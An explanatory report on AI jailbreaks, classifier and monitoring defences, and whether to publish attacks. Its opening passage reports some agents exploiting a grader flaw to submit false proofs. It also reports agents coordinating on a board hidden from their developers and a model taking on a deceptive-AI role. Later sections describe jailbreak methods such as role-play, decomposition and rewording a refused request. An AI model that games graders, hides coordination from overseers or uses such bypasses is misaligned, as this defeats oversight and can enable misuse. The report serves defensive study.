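Although 86 percent of the agents did not cheat, nearly half of the results (34 of 71) were worthless. This is better evidence than the Hugging Face incident that a group can behave badly even if its members are good. A single discovery of a way to cheat was enough to cause this, because every agent received it through the library and the grader accepted it each time.

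Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 objected and 14 cheated. The objectors checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints. One confirmed that the flaw worked, refused to use it, reported it and quit. Several proposed repairs. Nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise a cheat.

The converts' reasons resemble those of the Hugging Face agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one saw other agents cheat without penalty and decided that the threat in the system prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work after problems disappeared while they were still trying to prove them.

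The Gemini agents and OpenAI's agents were in situations that differed in ways that would affect any model, so their behaviour doesn't establish that Gemini agents are more honest. Among DeepMind's agents, each conjecture went to whichever agent submitted a proof first, so an honest agent lost out when another cheated and had its own reason to complain. On ExploitGym, a cheat that worked for one agent could help all the others, and an agent would have gained nothing by reporting it. DeepMind's agents also had an official place to send complaints, while several of OpenAI's could not identify anyone to report to. At least one of the agents that objected guessed that it was in a test of alignment, which may have improved its behaviour.

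The open channels had mixed effects. The library spread the false proofs but also let honest agents discover them, and the board and private messages let those agents warn each other. The Indian Express contrasts these channels with the improvised ones that the Hugging Face agents used to coordinate out of their developer's sight. The Next Web reports that the DeepMind pattern reappeared in independent runs, so the whistleblowing was probably not a fluke of one simulation.

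Tests of single agents can easily miss this kind of failure. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding and using a certain cheat, an evaluator who runs it 20 times will most likely see nothing wrong. In a group of 100 agents that act independently, the chance that at least one finds and uses the cheat is about 63 percent. With 1,200 agents, it is more than 99.99 percent. If the agents share whatever works, the group's behaviour can depend more on its worst-behaved member than on the average one.

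## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Safety training changes the model itself, but developers cannot count on every model to behave well, so they also put checks around their models. Classifiers check a request or an answer, other systems monitor a whole conversation or everything an account does, and a few monitor the messages that agents send each other. Each check can only catch harm that is visible in what it examines. Each defence also uses computing power, adds delay or leads to refusals of harmless requests.

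### Training the model

In principle, training could teach a model to refuse any request whose harm is recognisable from the conversation, including one presented as role-play or fiction. Training can't do much when the conversation looks innocent, for example because it contains only one part of a harmful task or because the user has given a believable false identity.

Safety training alone has done little to stop determined attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, replayed a random tenth of the prompts that people had written to attack a version of Claude against different defences. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them. Safety training lowered this only to about 14 percent, while adding classifiers lowered it to 0.5 percent. The first figure is low probably because the attackers had often changed the meaning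 of the original questions. The prompts were meant to get past classifiers as well as training, so this was a hard test for training alone.

More capable models do not necessarily resist attacks better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks on them succeeded. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success. The institute thinks that a model's resistance depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into defences.

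Training against one kind of attack can make a model refuse too much, as when Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question asked in a role-play. Activation capping, which keeps a model near its assistant role while it runs, mostly avoided this problem in tests, but many role-play jailbreaks still worked.

### Classifiers that read requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that scores a text as harmful or harmless. A classifier that reads the model's answers is well suited to detecting role-play jailbreaks, because a fraudulent letter is the same whichever character writes it, but it is poorly suited to detecting decomposition, where each answer may be harmless.

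Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks advice on acquiring restricted ones. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs then translate or paraphrase them, or combine them with known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the list and repeats the process.

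One classifier reads the request. A second scores the answer again after every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

The aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to give detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues consider these the most dangerous kind because a non-expert would need help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong.

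Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, to try to break it, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant matched the unguarded model's detail on six questions.

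Even six out of ten is less useful than it sounds if the attacker needs every step. Suppose a process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a partial answer may be enough for some, so this only illustrates why a leaky defence can still help.

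The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent in automated tests with kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of real conversations, which is only about 19 of the 5,000 tested. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry, so it affects students and chemists more than other users.

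These good results belong to two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, whereas the practical version faced automated attacks.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. It checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look innocent by itself. Processing more text takes more compute, so the final version works in two stages.

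The first stage is a linear probe, which uses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. For each token, it calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system averages the scores of recent tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the average is high, a classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. A false alarm from the probe costs some computing but does not by itself refuse anyone, so Anthropic can make the probe fairly suspicious.

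The saving follows from a short formula. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In an earlier two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, which lowers the figure to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier version's.

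Anthropic again paid people to attack each version. It counted a weakness as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
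| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. The last system also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single case. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between some rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

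Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. That is encouraging, but paid participants also found none for the earlier two-stage version, and experts outside the programme later reported universal jailbreaks for it.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025. Most of that improvement seems to have come before the new design, since they measured a rate of only 0.073 percent for the previous generation. At 0.05 percent, a service that handled a million requests a day would refuse about 500 of them, though some of those refusals would presumably be correct.

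All these tests concern weapons that can kill on a large scale. The classifiers were not trained to stop romance scams or fake news sites. To train them for that, a developer would have to define harm in areas where harmless and harmful texts look much more alike.

### AutoDefense

An earlier project, *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used three agents to filter another model's answers. The first agent worked out the intention behind an answer, the second guessed what request might have produced it, and the third decided whether to block it. The agents never received the real request, so a jailbreak that depended on its wording could not easily affect them.

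With agents built on a small Llama 2 model, a three-agent filter lowered the success rate of a jailbreak against GPT-3.5 from 55.74 to 7.95 percent. A single agent that did all three jobs lowered it to 9.44 percent, so most of the benefit came from checking the answer at all. The three agents wrongly blocked fewer harmless answers than the single agent (6.76 versus 9.24 percent) but took longer per check (6.95 versus 2.81 seconds).

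Zeng and colleagues conclude that more agents usually help, but in their tests of nine defending models, three agents let fewer attacks through than one did with four of the models and more with the other five. Only two models improved on both attacks and wrongly blocked answers. In most cases, dividing the work among agents made the filter either stricter or more lenient, which a developer can often achieve with less computation by changing a threshold.

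### Conversations and accounts

When a user spreads a goal over several conversations, the company can still connect them through the user's account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the safety document published with that model, lists a conversation monitor, action against individual users ("actor level enforcement") and trust-based access as separate defences. Zvi's *GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI's reason for layering defences in the next model: "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse."

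Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a classifier, but they also help the company notice the attacker. If a classifier flags one harmful attempt in ten, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

The paid tests of Anthropic's classifiers probably understate this advantage, because participants in the 2025 programme could keep trying after the system had blocked them several times. A company can suspend a customer who does the same.

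Suspending people on suspicion can lock out many honest users. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone planning serious harm, and a detector catches 90 percent of these accounts but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 honest ones. More than nine in ten flagged users would be innocent, so someone has to review the cases, which takes time. GTG-1002 had broken into several organisations before Anthropic finished banning its accounts.

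Account-level detection works less well when an attacker uses many accounts or several companies' models. Its success rate is hard to know, because developers can publish only the cases they caught.

Checking who owns an account is a more promising defence against users who lie about who they are. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes programmes that reserve the model's most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for defenders OpenAI has vetted. Because this vetting happens outside the conversation, a user's claim to be a security tester matters less. Honest testers who cannot get approval lose some of the model's help. OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 preview was partly meant to test whether legitimate users could still work normally.

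### Messages between agents

In a group of agents, a defence can also monitor the messages between agents, and may be able to stop a false claim or harmful instruction before others act on it. In the contagion model, blocking these messages lowers β, the chance that an infected agent passes the problem on, and removing bad material from agents' memories raises γ, the rate of recovery. But the developer has to know where the agents are communicating. A monitor on the official channels would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up for themselves in July 2026.

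Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a defence called STAR, described in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*. They tested it on groups of five agents that discussed a multiple-choice question for three rounds and then voted. Two of the five were hostile and worked together to make the group choose a particular wrong answer.

After each round, STAR splits every agent's message into sentences. Another language model judges whether each sentence is true, states how confident it is, and writes a correction for any sentence it judges false. An agent's suspicion score is

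suspicion = sum of the confidence values for its false sentences

For example, an agent with two false sentences, at confidence 0.9 and 0.7, scores 1.6. If the score is above a set threshold, STAR adds the corrections to the agent's message before the others read it and leaves the agent out of the final vote. The true sentences stay in place to preserve anything useful in them.

Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, STAR raised the share of questions that groups under cooperative attack answered correctly from 30.3 percent without a defence to 69.6 percent. It cut the share on which they chose the attackers' answer from 67.2 percent to 19.2 percent. Across both cooperative and independent attacks, Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 36.76 percentage points in correct answers and a fall of 45.17 points in successful attacks.

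Correcting the messages mattered more than excluding suspects from the vote. Groups under cooperative attack answered 62.7 percent of questions correctly without the exclusions, compared with 42.5 percent without the corrections. This fits the idea that the damage happens mainly while agents are influencing one another.

STAR roughly doubled the text the models had to process, from 17,707 to 36,029 tokens per question. A rival defence, ARGUS, increased it more than sevenfold. STAR identified over 70 percent of the hostile agents in every setting, but this figure does not measure how many honest agents it wrongly suspected.

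These tests favour a defence that checks facts, because every question had a correct answer and the checking model may often have known it. But agents can cooperate to do harm without making any false statements. An agent that reports having opened a forbidden file may be telling the truth, and in Check Point's experiments a change in teammates' behaviour was enough to make another agent break the rule. STAR might therefore do little against agents that agree to do harm and are truthful about it.

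### How long it takes to find a way through

Success rates on a fixed set of attacks are a poor guide to how well a defence will withstand an attacker who keeps inventing new ones. AISI therefore measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. By the time of its report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

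The fortyfold increase compares two systems, so it is not a measured trend for the industry. The experts could use an already public weakness on the first system, but had to develop something new on the second. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time someone else had spent finding the public weakness.

Protection also varies widely by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber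 jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates how much it costs to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading models and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks differed more than a hundredfold between them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's results, because OpenAI says it dealt with the specific attacks reported before release, but it does show that the results depend heavily on who is searching and when.

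Making jailbreaks take longer to find is real progress. Most people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 did so only once, and few amateurs are likely to persist through a task that takes an expert a working day and, AISI expects, would take a novice far longer. Every extra hour also gives the company more chances to notice the attacker's account. AISI argues that strong safeguards create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers cannot yet use it easily. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

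Seven hours is still not much work for a state or a well-funded criminal group, and the figure covers only the first discovery. If the person who finds a jailbreak shares it, the next attacker may need only minutes, until the developer fixes the weakness. Automation could also shorten the first search. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

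### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these defences depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and leave out any classifier. The developer has no account to suspend and cannot patch the copies. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters and monitor its customers, but an attacker can run a copy elsewhere.

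Another option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models without much loss of other abilities, but that the protection may not survive further training intended to undo it.

Open-weight models also limit how long the defences on closed models can delay an attacker. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker blocked by a closed model's safeguards may therefore need to wait only about half a year for a comparable model without them.

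## Does publishing a demonstration help attackers or defenders more?

Developers can only defend against an attack they know about. A published demonstration tells them about it, but it tells attackers too.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because people might have used them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders have to study an attack to stop it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

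Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often work for software flaws but might not for AI. They considered only the effect on misuse. A publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worthwhile for its other benefits to science and the public.

### What decides the balance

How much attackers gain from a paper depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A state's hacking team may gain little because it can make the discovery itself, and someone with no technical skill may gain little because they can't apply it. Attackers between these two gain the most, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

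Who benefits from a publication depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mostly helps skilled people who were close to finding it themselves, while working code helps people who could not have written it. A finished jailbreak prompt can help almost anyone, because they only need to copy it.

Defenders gain more if they did not already know about the weakness, if publication gets more people working on it, and if a fix is easy to distribute. Software flaws do well on these measures because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks do badly because their flaws can be hard to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

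Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits useful human habits. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection programs help only partly, because an attacker who has the detector can keep trying fakes until one gets past it.

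The paper is older than public chat models, and jailbreaks fall between its examples. A single jailbreak prompt is like a software flaw, because the developer of a closed model can block it for all users at once. The underlying weakness is more like the master key, because it comes partly from abilities users want, such as following instructions and playing characters.

### How long attackers have

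An invented example makes the trade-off easier to follow. Suppose that researchers find a weakness in month 0. Exposure is the time during which attackers know about the weakness and no fix exists:

exposure = month of the fix − month in which attackers learn of it

If the fix comes first, exposure is zero. The table shows the example with and without publicity speeding up the fix.

| Invented case | Attackers learn of it | Fix | Exposure |
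|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Month 3 | Month 12 | 9 months |
| Published at once | Month 0 | Month 2 | 2 months |
| Unpublished, hard to fix | Month 3 | Month 24 | 21 months |
| Published at once, hard to fix | Month 0 | Month 24 | 24 months |

Publication shortens exposure only if it speeds up the fix by more than it speeds up the attackers. In the first version, the fix comes ten months earlier and the attacks come three months earlier, so publication shortens exposure by seven months. In the second, the attacks still come three months earlier but the fix comes no sooner, so publication lengthens exposure by three months.

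Telling only the developer might work better than either choice. If a private warning also produced a fix in month 2, attackers who found the weakness in month 3 would be too late to exploit it. Immediate publication therefore has an advantage only if the developer would ignore a private warning or act on it slowly.

The rule leaves out the number of attackers. Suppose ten people would find the weakness on their own, and 200 would use it after reading about it. Without publication, the weakness is exposed for nine months, which gives the ten attackers 90 person-months to do harm. With publication, it is exposed for only two months, but the 200 attackers have 400 person-months, more than four times as many.

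It also leaves out severity. Two months of exposure may be acceptable if the weakness lets people write offensive poems, but not if one successful attack could kill thousands. Even a long exposure may do little damage if a weaker model would give the attacker the same help.

The rule fits open-weight models poorly because copies that people have already downloaded may stay exposed forever, and publication can only make that exposure start sooner. Defenders still benefit if they can protect likely targets another way, or if developers use the finding to make later models safer.

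### Arguments for publishing

Publication lets outsiders check what a company claims. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that developers update closed models without announcing it, so researchers often can't tell which version they tested or repeat an earlier result. Test scores can also mislead. If a developer filters answers with the same model that grades the test, the defence will get a perfect score even if that model fails to recognise some harmful answers. Outsiders need to know how an attack and a defence work to catch such problems.

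But checking doesn't always require publishing the attack. AISI reports how long its experts took to find a jailbreak without revealing the jailbreak itself. However, this only works if the developer or the government gives testers access. Rando and colleagues warn that other fields have suffered serious security breaches after keeping researchers from examining their systems.

Publicity can also put pressure on a company to fix a weakness. This probably works for a single prompt, since leaving a famous jailbreak open is embarrassing and blocking it is easy. But a company under pressure may fix only what people are complaining about. After OpenAI's update of November 2023, small changes of wording made some of the jailbreaks it had stopped work again.

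People who publish demonstrations often also argue that attackers already know the method. This argument is strong in the case of role-play jailbreaks, which amateurs were sharing before researchers studied them. If attackers already have a method, publishing it can't give them a head start, and defenders benefit if it leads to a faster fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that attackers differ in what they already know. People who point to a state agency that already has the knowledge can forget the many less capable people who don't. Defenders differ too. A large AI company employs people to look for weaknesses, so it may already know about this one and learn little from publication.

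Shevlane and Dafoe reject a related argument for publishing, that someone else will publish the result soon anyway. If every research group reasoned this way, all of them would publish, and each could say that its own paper had made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Arguments against publishing

The most direct danger of publishing a demonstration is that readers can copy the prompt. For closed models, researchers can reduce this danger by describing the weakness without printing the prompt, and developers can easily block a prompt they have read. But omitting the prompt protects less than it seems to, because a good description helps other people write and share their own versions.

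Automated attacks are harder to block than single prompts. A developer can block one of Shah and colleagues' role prompts, but their method can generate another batch in minutes. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people were still better than programs at finding the worst failures. That gap has probably narrowed now that AISI has an automated method.

Defenders can use the same programs. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, learn partly from known jailbreaks, so a steady supply of new ones improves their training. A developer can also run an attack program before releasing a model, when no attacker has access to it. But the developer has to stop nearly every working prompt, because an attacker needs only one. A published attack program therefore seems most useful to defenders when they get it well before everyone else.

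The strongest objection concerns weaknesses that nobody can fix, and decomposition is close to being one. Publishing a better way to split up a goal is like the second version of the invented example, in which attackers gain three months and the fix comes no sooner.

People may still need to know about a weakness that has no fix. A bank deciding whether to let an agent move money should know that outsiders can mislead the agent, so that it can limit what the agent may do. But this benefit comes mainly from the first few demonstrations, because once banks know about the weakness, they learn little from further ones.

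Publication can also affect models directly, because developers train them on text from the internet. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, quotes an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4. Without any attacker asking it to, an early version of the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because its training text included the published transcripts. Anthropic mostly removed the behaviour with further training. It also said it would mark future transcripts so that developers can keep them out of training data, though this helps only if other developers look for the mark.

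### Papers that teach little

These arguments assume that a publication contains something worth knowing. In a 2025 post for the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference, Javier Rando of ETH Zurich argues that most new jailbreak papers do not. He compares this work to researchers' years-long competition for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures.

Rando distinguishes finding a new weakness from finding a better way to exploit an old one, and his most common example of the second is role-play. Researchers already know that a fictional setting can get around a refusal, so they learn nothing new from another setting that works 5 percent more often. They also learn nothing new from a small change that revives a blocked prompt, because they know that blocking a prompt leaves the weakness in place. He notes that researchers still test defences with the original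 version of GCG, an early automated attack, and mostly ignore its slightly improved successors.

He would accept a paper that breaks a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or one that studies a new kind of system, such as agents. By this standard, some work on groups of agents is worth publishing because it tests what happens when one model refuses and another takes over. A paper that only rewords harmful requests in a new tone would be harder to justify.

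Rando records three objections from colleagues:

- Researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should do some of the judging. He agrees, but thinks that asking the question still helps people choose better projects.
- Even small advances bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees with this too, but would rather they learned on problems where their work could make more difference.
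- Models are getting harder to jailbreak, so the research may be working. He accepts that products have improved, but thinks most of the improvement comes from layers of hidden safeguards around the models. Every system still fails against some attack.

The last reply is partly out of date, since Anthropic has published a good deal about its classifiers and AISI's experts have taken longer to bypass newer safeguards. But they did bypass them, so Rando's point about the worst case still holds.

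In their paper, Rando and colleagues give two good reasons for research on attacks, and ask researchers to say which one they have. The first is to expose a real danger, which a demonstration can do without measuring the harm exactly, as long as the harm is clear and immediate. The second is to understand why attacks work, for which they recommend small, precisely defined problems. For instance, researchers could compare defences properly by limiting attackers to an opening of fixed length. A new role-play prompt with a higher success rate often neither exposes a real danger nor helps explain why attacks work.

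Rando and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks are a hard problem, even though there are some answers that a model should never give to anyone. They say the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including a series of harmless answers, which makes it hard even to tell when a developer has succeeded.

Rando's complaint is about wasted effort, but it also bears on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. A paper with no new idea gives defenders little except some prompts to block, but it can still help attackers, who only need a prompt that currently works. Printing the prompts may therefore be hardest to justify in the papers that offer the least insight.

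### PromptLock

In late August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, and often steals copies, so that criminals can demand money. PromptLock contained written instructions for an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote the malicious code while the program was running.

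Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built the program at New York University as an experiment, described in *Ransomware 3.0*, to find out whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish. During testing they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and ESET found it there without knowing where it came from, according to Infosecurity Magazine. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of its mistake two days after its announcement.

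ESET was more careful than this account suggests. It reported that PromptLock had not appeared in any attack and was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September it added that the researchers had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled ESET's samples. ESET still calls PromptLock the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Some of the confusion came from the press. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said that ESET had reported finding the program "in the wild", meaning in use by criminals.

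Raz and colleagues state that they released no usable ransomware samples. Yet ESET lists seven samples that it found on VirusTotal. The prototype could not spread through a network or hide itself well, so the files may have been of little use to a criminal. Still, the team had less control over its prototype than the statement implies. A clear label inside the files would probably have prevented the false alarm.

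The case gives some support to the argument for publishing demonstrations as a warning. The paper tells defenders that they can no longer rely only on the usual signs of ransomware, and recommends that they monitor access to sensitive files and control which programs may contact a language model. Defenders can take both measures without the cooperation of an AI company.

No AI company could have fixed this, because Raz and colleagues used open-weight models and say they did not try to jailbreak them. Each organisation therefore has to protect its own computers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a defence exists but is difficult to spread. Publication could reduce harm only if enough organisations acted on the warning before criminals used the idea.

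Tom's Hardware predicted that the study would inspire imitators, especially because a complete run cost about 70 cents. Google later reported malware that uses language models in real operations, and NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* describes attackers as creating "similar malware". This doesn't show that anyone copied the prototype, because criminals already had the models and a strong financial motive, and could easily have had the same idea.

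### Claude Fable 5

PromptLock became public by accident. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a weakness in a model privately, and the consequences were much larger.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Two days later Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers got around Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. On 12 June the government placed both models under export controls.

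Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The researchers gave the models code that contained security flaws, some known and some planted for the test. Fable refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to repair the code instead, it complied, and they turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. This took several manual steps.

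Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denies that the researchers bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and in her view a model that could not help with this would be worse at defence.

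However, Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws in someone else's software. Fable had also refused much the same work when it was described differently, and getting a model to comply by rewording a request comes close to the usual meaning of a jailbreak.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), helps explain the disagreement. It says the company had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. The Amazon method got past the classifiers within that margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities beyond it. So the researchers got past a safeguard, and Moussouris could still be right that they obtained only ordinary defensive work.

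How much the method would have helped an attacker matters more than what to call it. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the method would have given attackers almost no extra help, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its models back. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the Amazon method had unlocked Mythos's abilities in Fable.

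The case strengthens the argument for independent checking. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she says her colleagues had not read the report. The public had to choose whether to believe Anthropic, an expert Anthropic had approached, or officials who mostly spoke anonymously. If Amazon had published its method, other specialists could have tried it on several models and quickly settled much of the factual dispute.

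Publishing the method would probably have done little harm, if Anthropic's tests are right, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Moussouris did describe it publicly during the shutdown, when outsiders could not use it against Fable, and Anthropic had added a new safeguard by the time the model returned. The shutdown kept exposure at zero, but it was an unusual and extremely expensive way to do so.

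Government pressure, not publicity, quickly produced a fix. Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time, but it admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this slows defenders while attackers carry on with open-weight and foreign models. She had said earlier that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Anthropic did block it, but if other models give the same help, the fix hinders honest programmers and hardly slows attackers.

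Under the exposure rule, this would count as a success because the fix arrived within three weeks. But the rule assumes that a fix is worth having, and this one may not have been.

Anthropic and several partners have since begun work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gives the attacker more ability, works for more kinds of task, takes less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to obtain. Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to obtain, and including a ready-made prompt also reduces the effort, but publication usually doesn't change what the jailbreak can do. Publishing a jailbreak that mostly provides what other models already offer could therefore be harmless, even if thousands of people read about it.

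### Do attackers use published jailbreaks?

None of the studies and company reports described so far counts how often attackers use the jailbreaks that researchers publish. Such a count would make the dispute much easier to settle. Shen and colleagues showed that users copy each other's prompts, but not how much harm those users did with them. Anthropic's case studies describe what attackers asked for, but rarely where they learned to ask for it.

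Another episode in Fable's first week provides the closest thing to a measurement. Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, claimed on X to have broken the model's safeguards with several agents working together, and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic examined the examples and found that some had not come from Fable. The rest, it said, contained only general information that was already public. The company also conducted a wider review of the model's recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards.

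This is weak evidence that the posts did no harm. The review covered only a short period and one company's model. Anthropic decided what counted as dangerous, and could find only misuse that its monitoring could recognise. Because Anthropic denies that the posts contained a working jailbreak, the review also provides little evidence about what happens after someone publishes one that works.

AI companies could run a better test by searching their logs for prompts worded like a published jailbreak and comparing the weeks before publication with the weeks after. They would have to count attempts and successes separately, because developers often block a prompt soon after it is published. Attempts might then rise tenfold while successes fell, and counting only successes would wrongly suggest that publication had deterred attackers. The companies would also need to distinguish curious users and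 researchers from people who meant harm, which is difficult because at first they may all paste in the same prompt.

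## How do researchers decide what to release?

Someone who finds a new jailbreak has to decide how much detail to publish, who should get the rest, and when. A researcher might send the prompts to the developer, wait three months, and then publish a paper that leaves them out. The main options help different people:

| Form of release | Attackers get | The developer gets | Other researchers get |
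|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Prompts or code that they can use at once | The same material at the same time | Everything they need to repeat the work |
| Results without prompts | An idea that they have to work out for themselves | A warning, but nothing to test against | A claim that they can only partly check |
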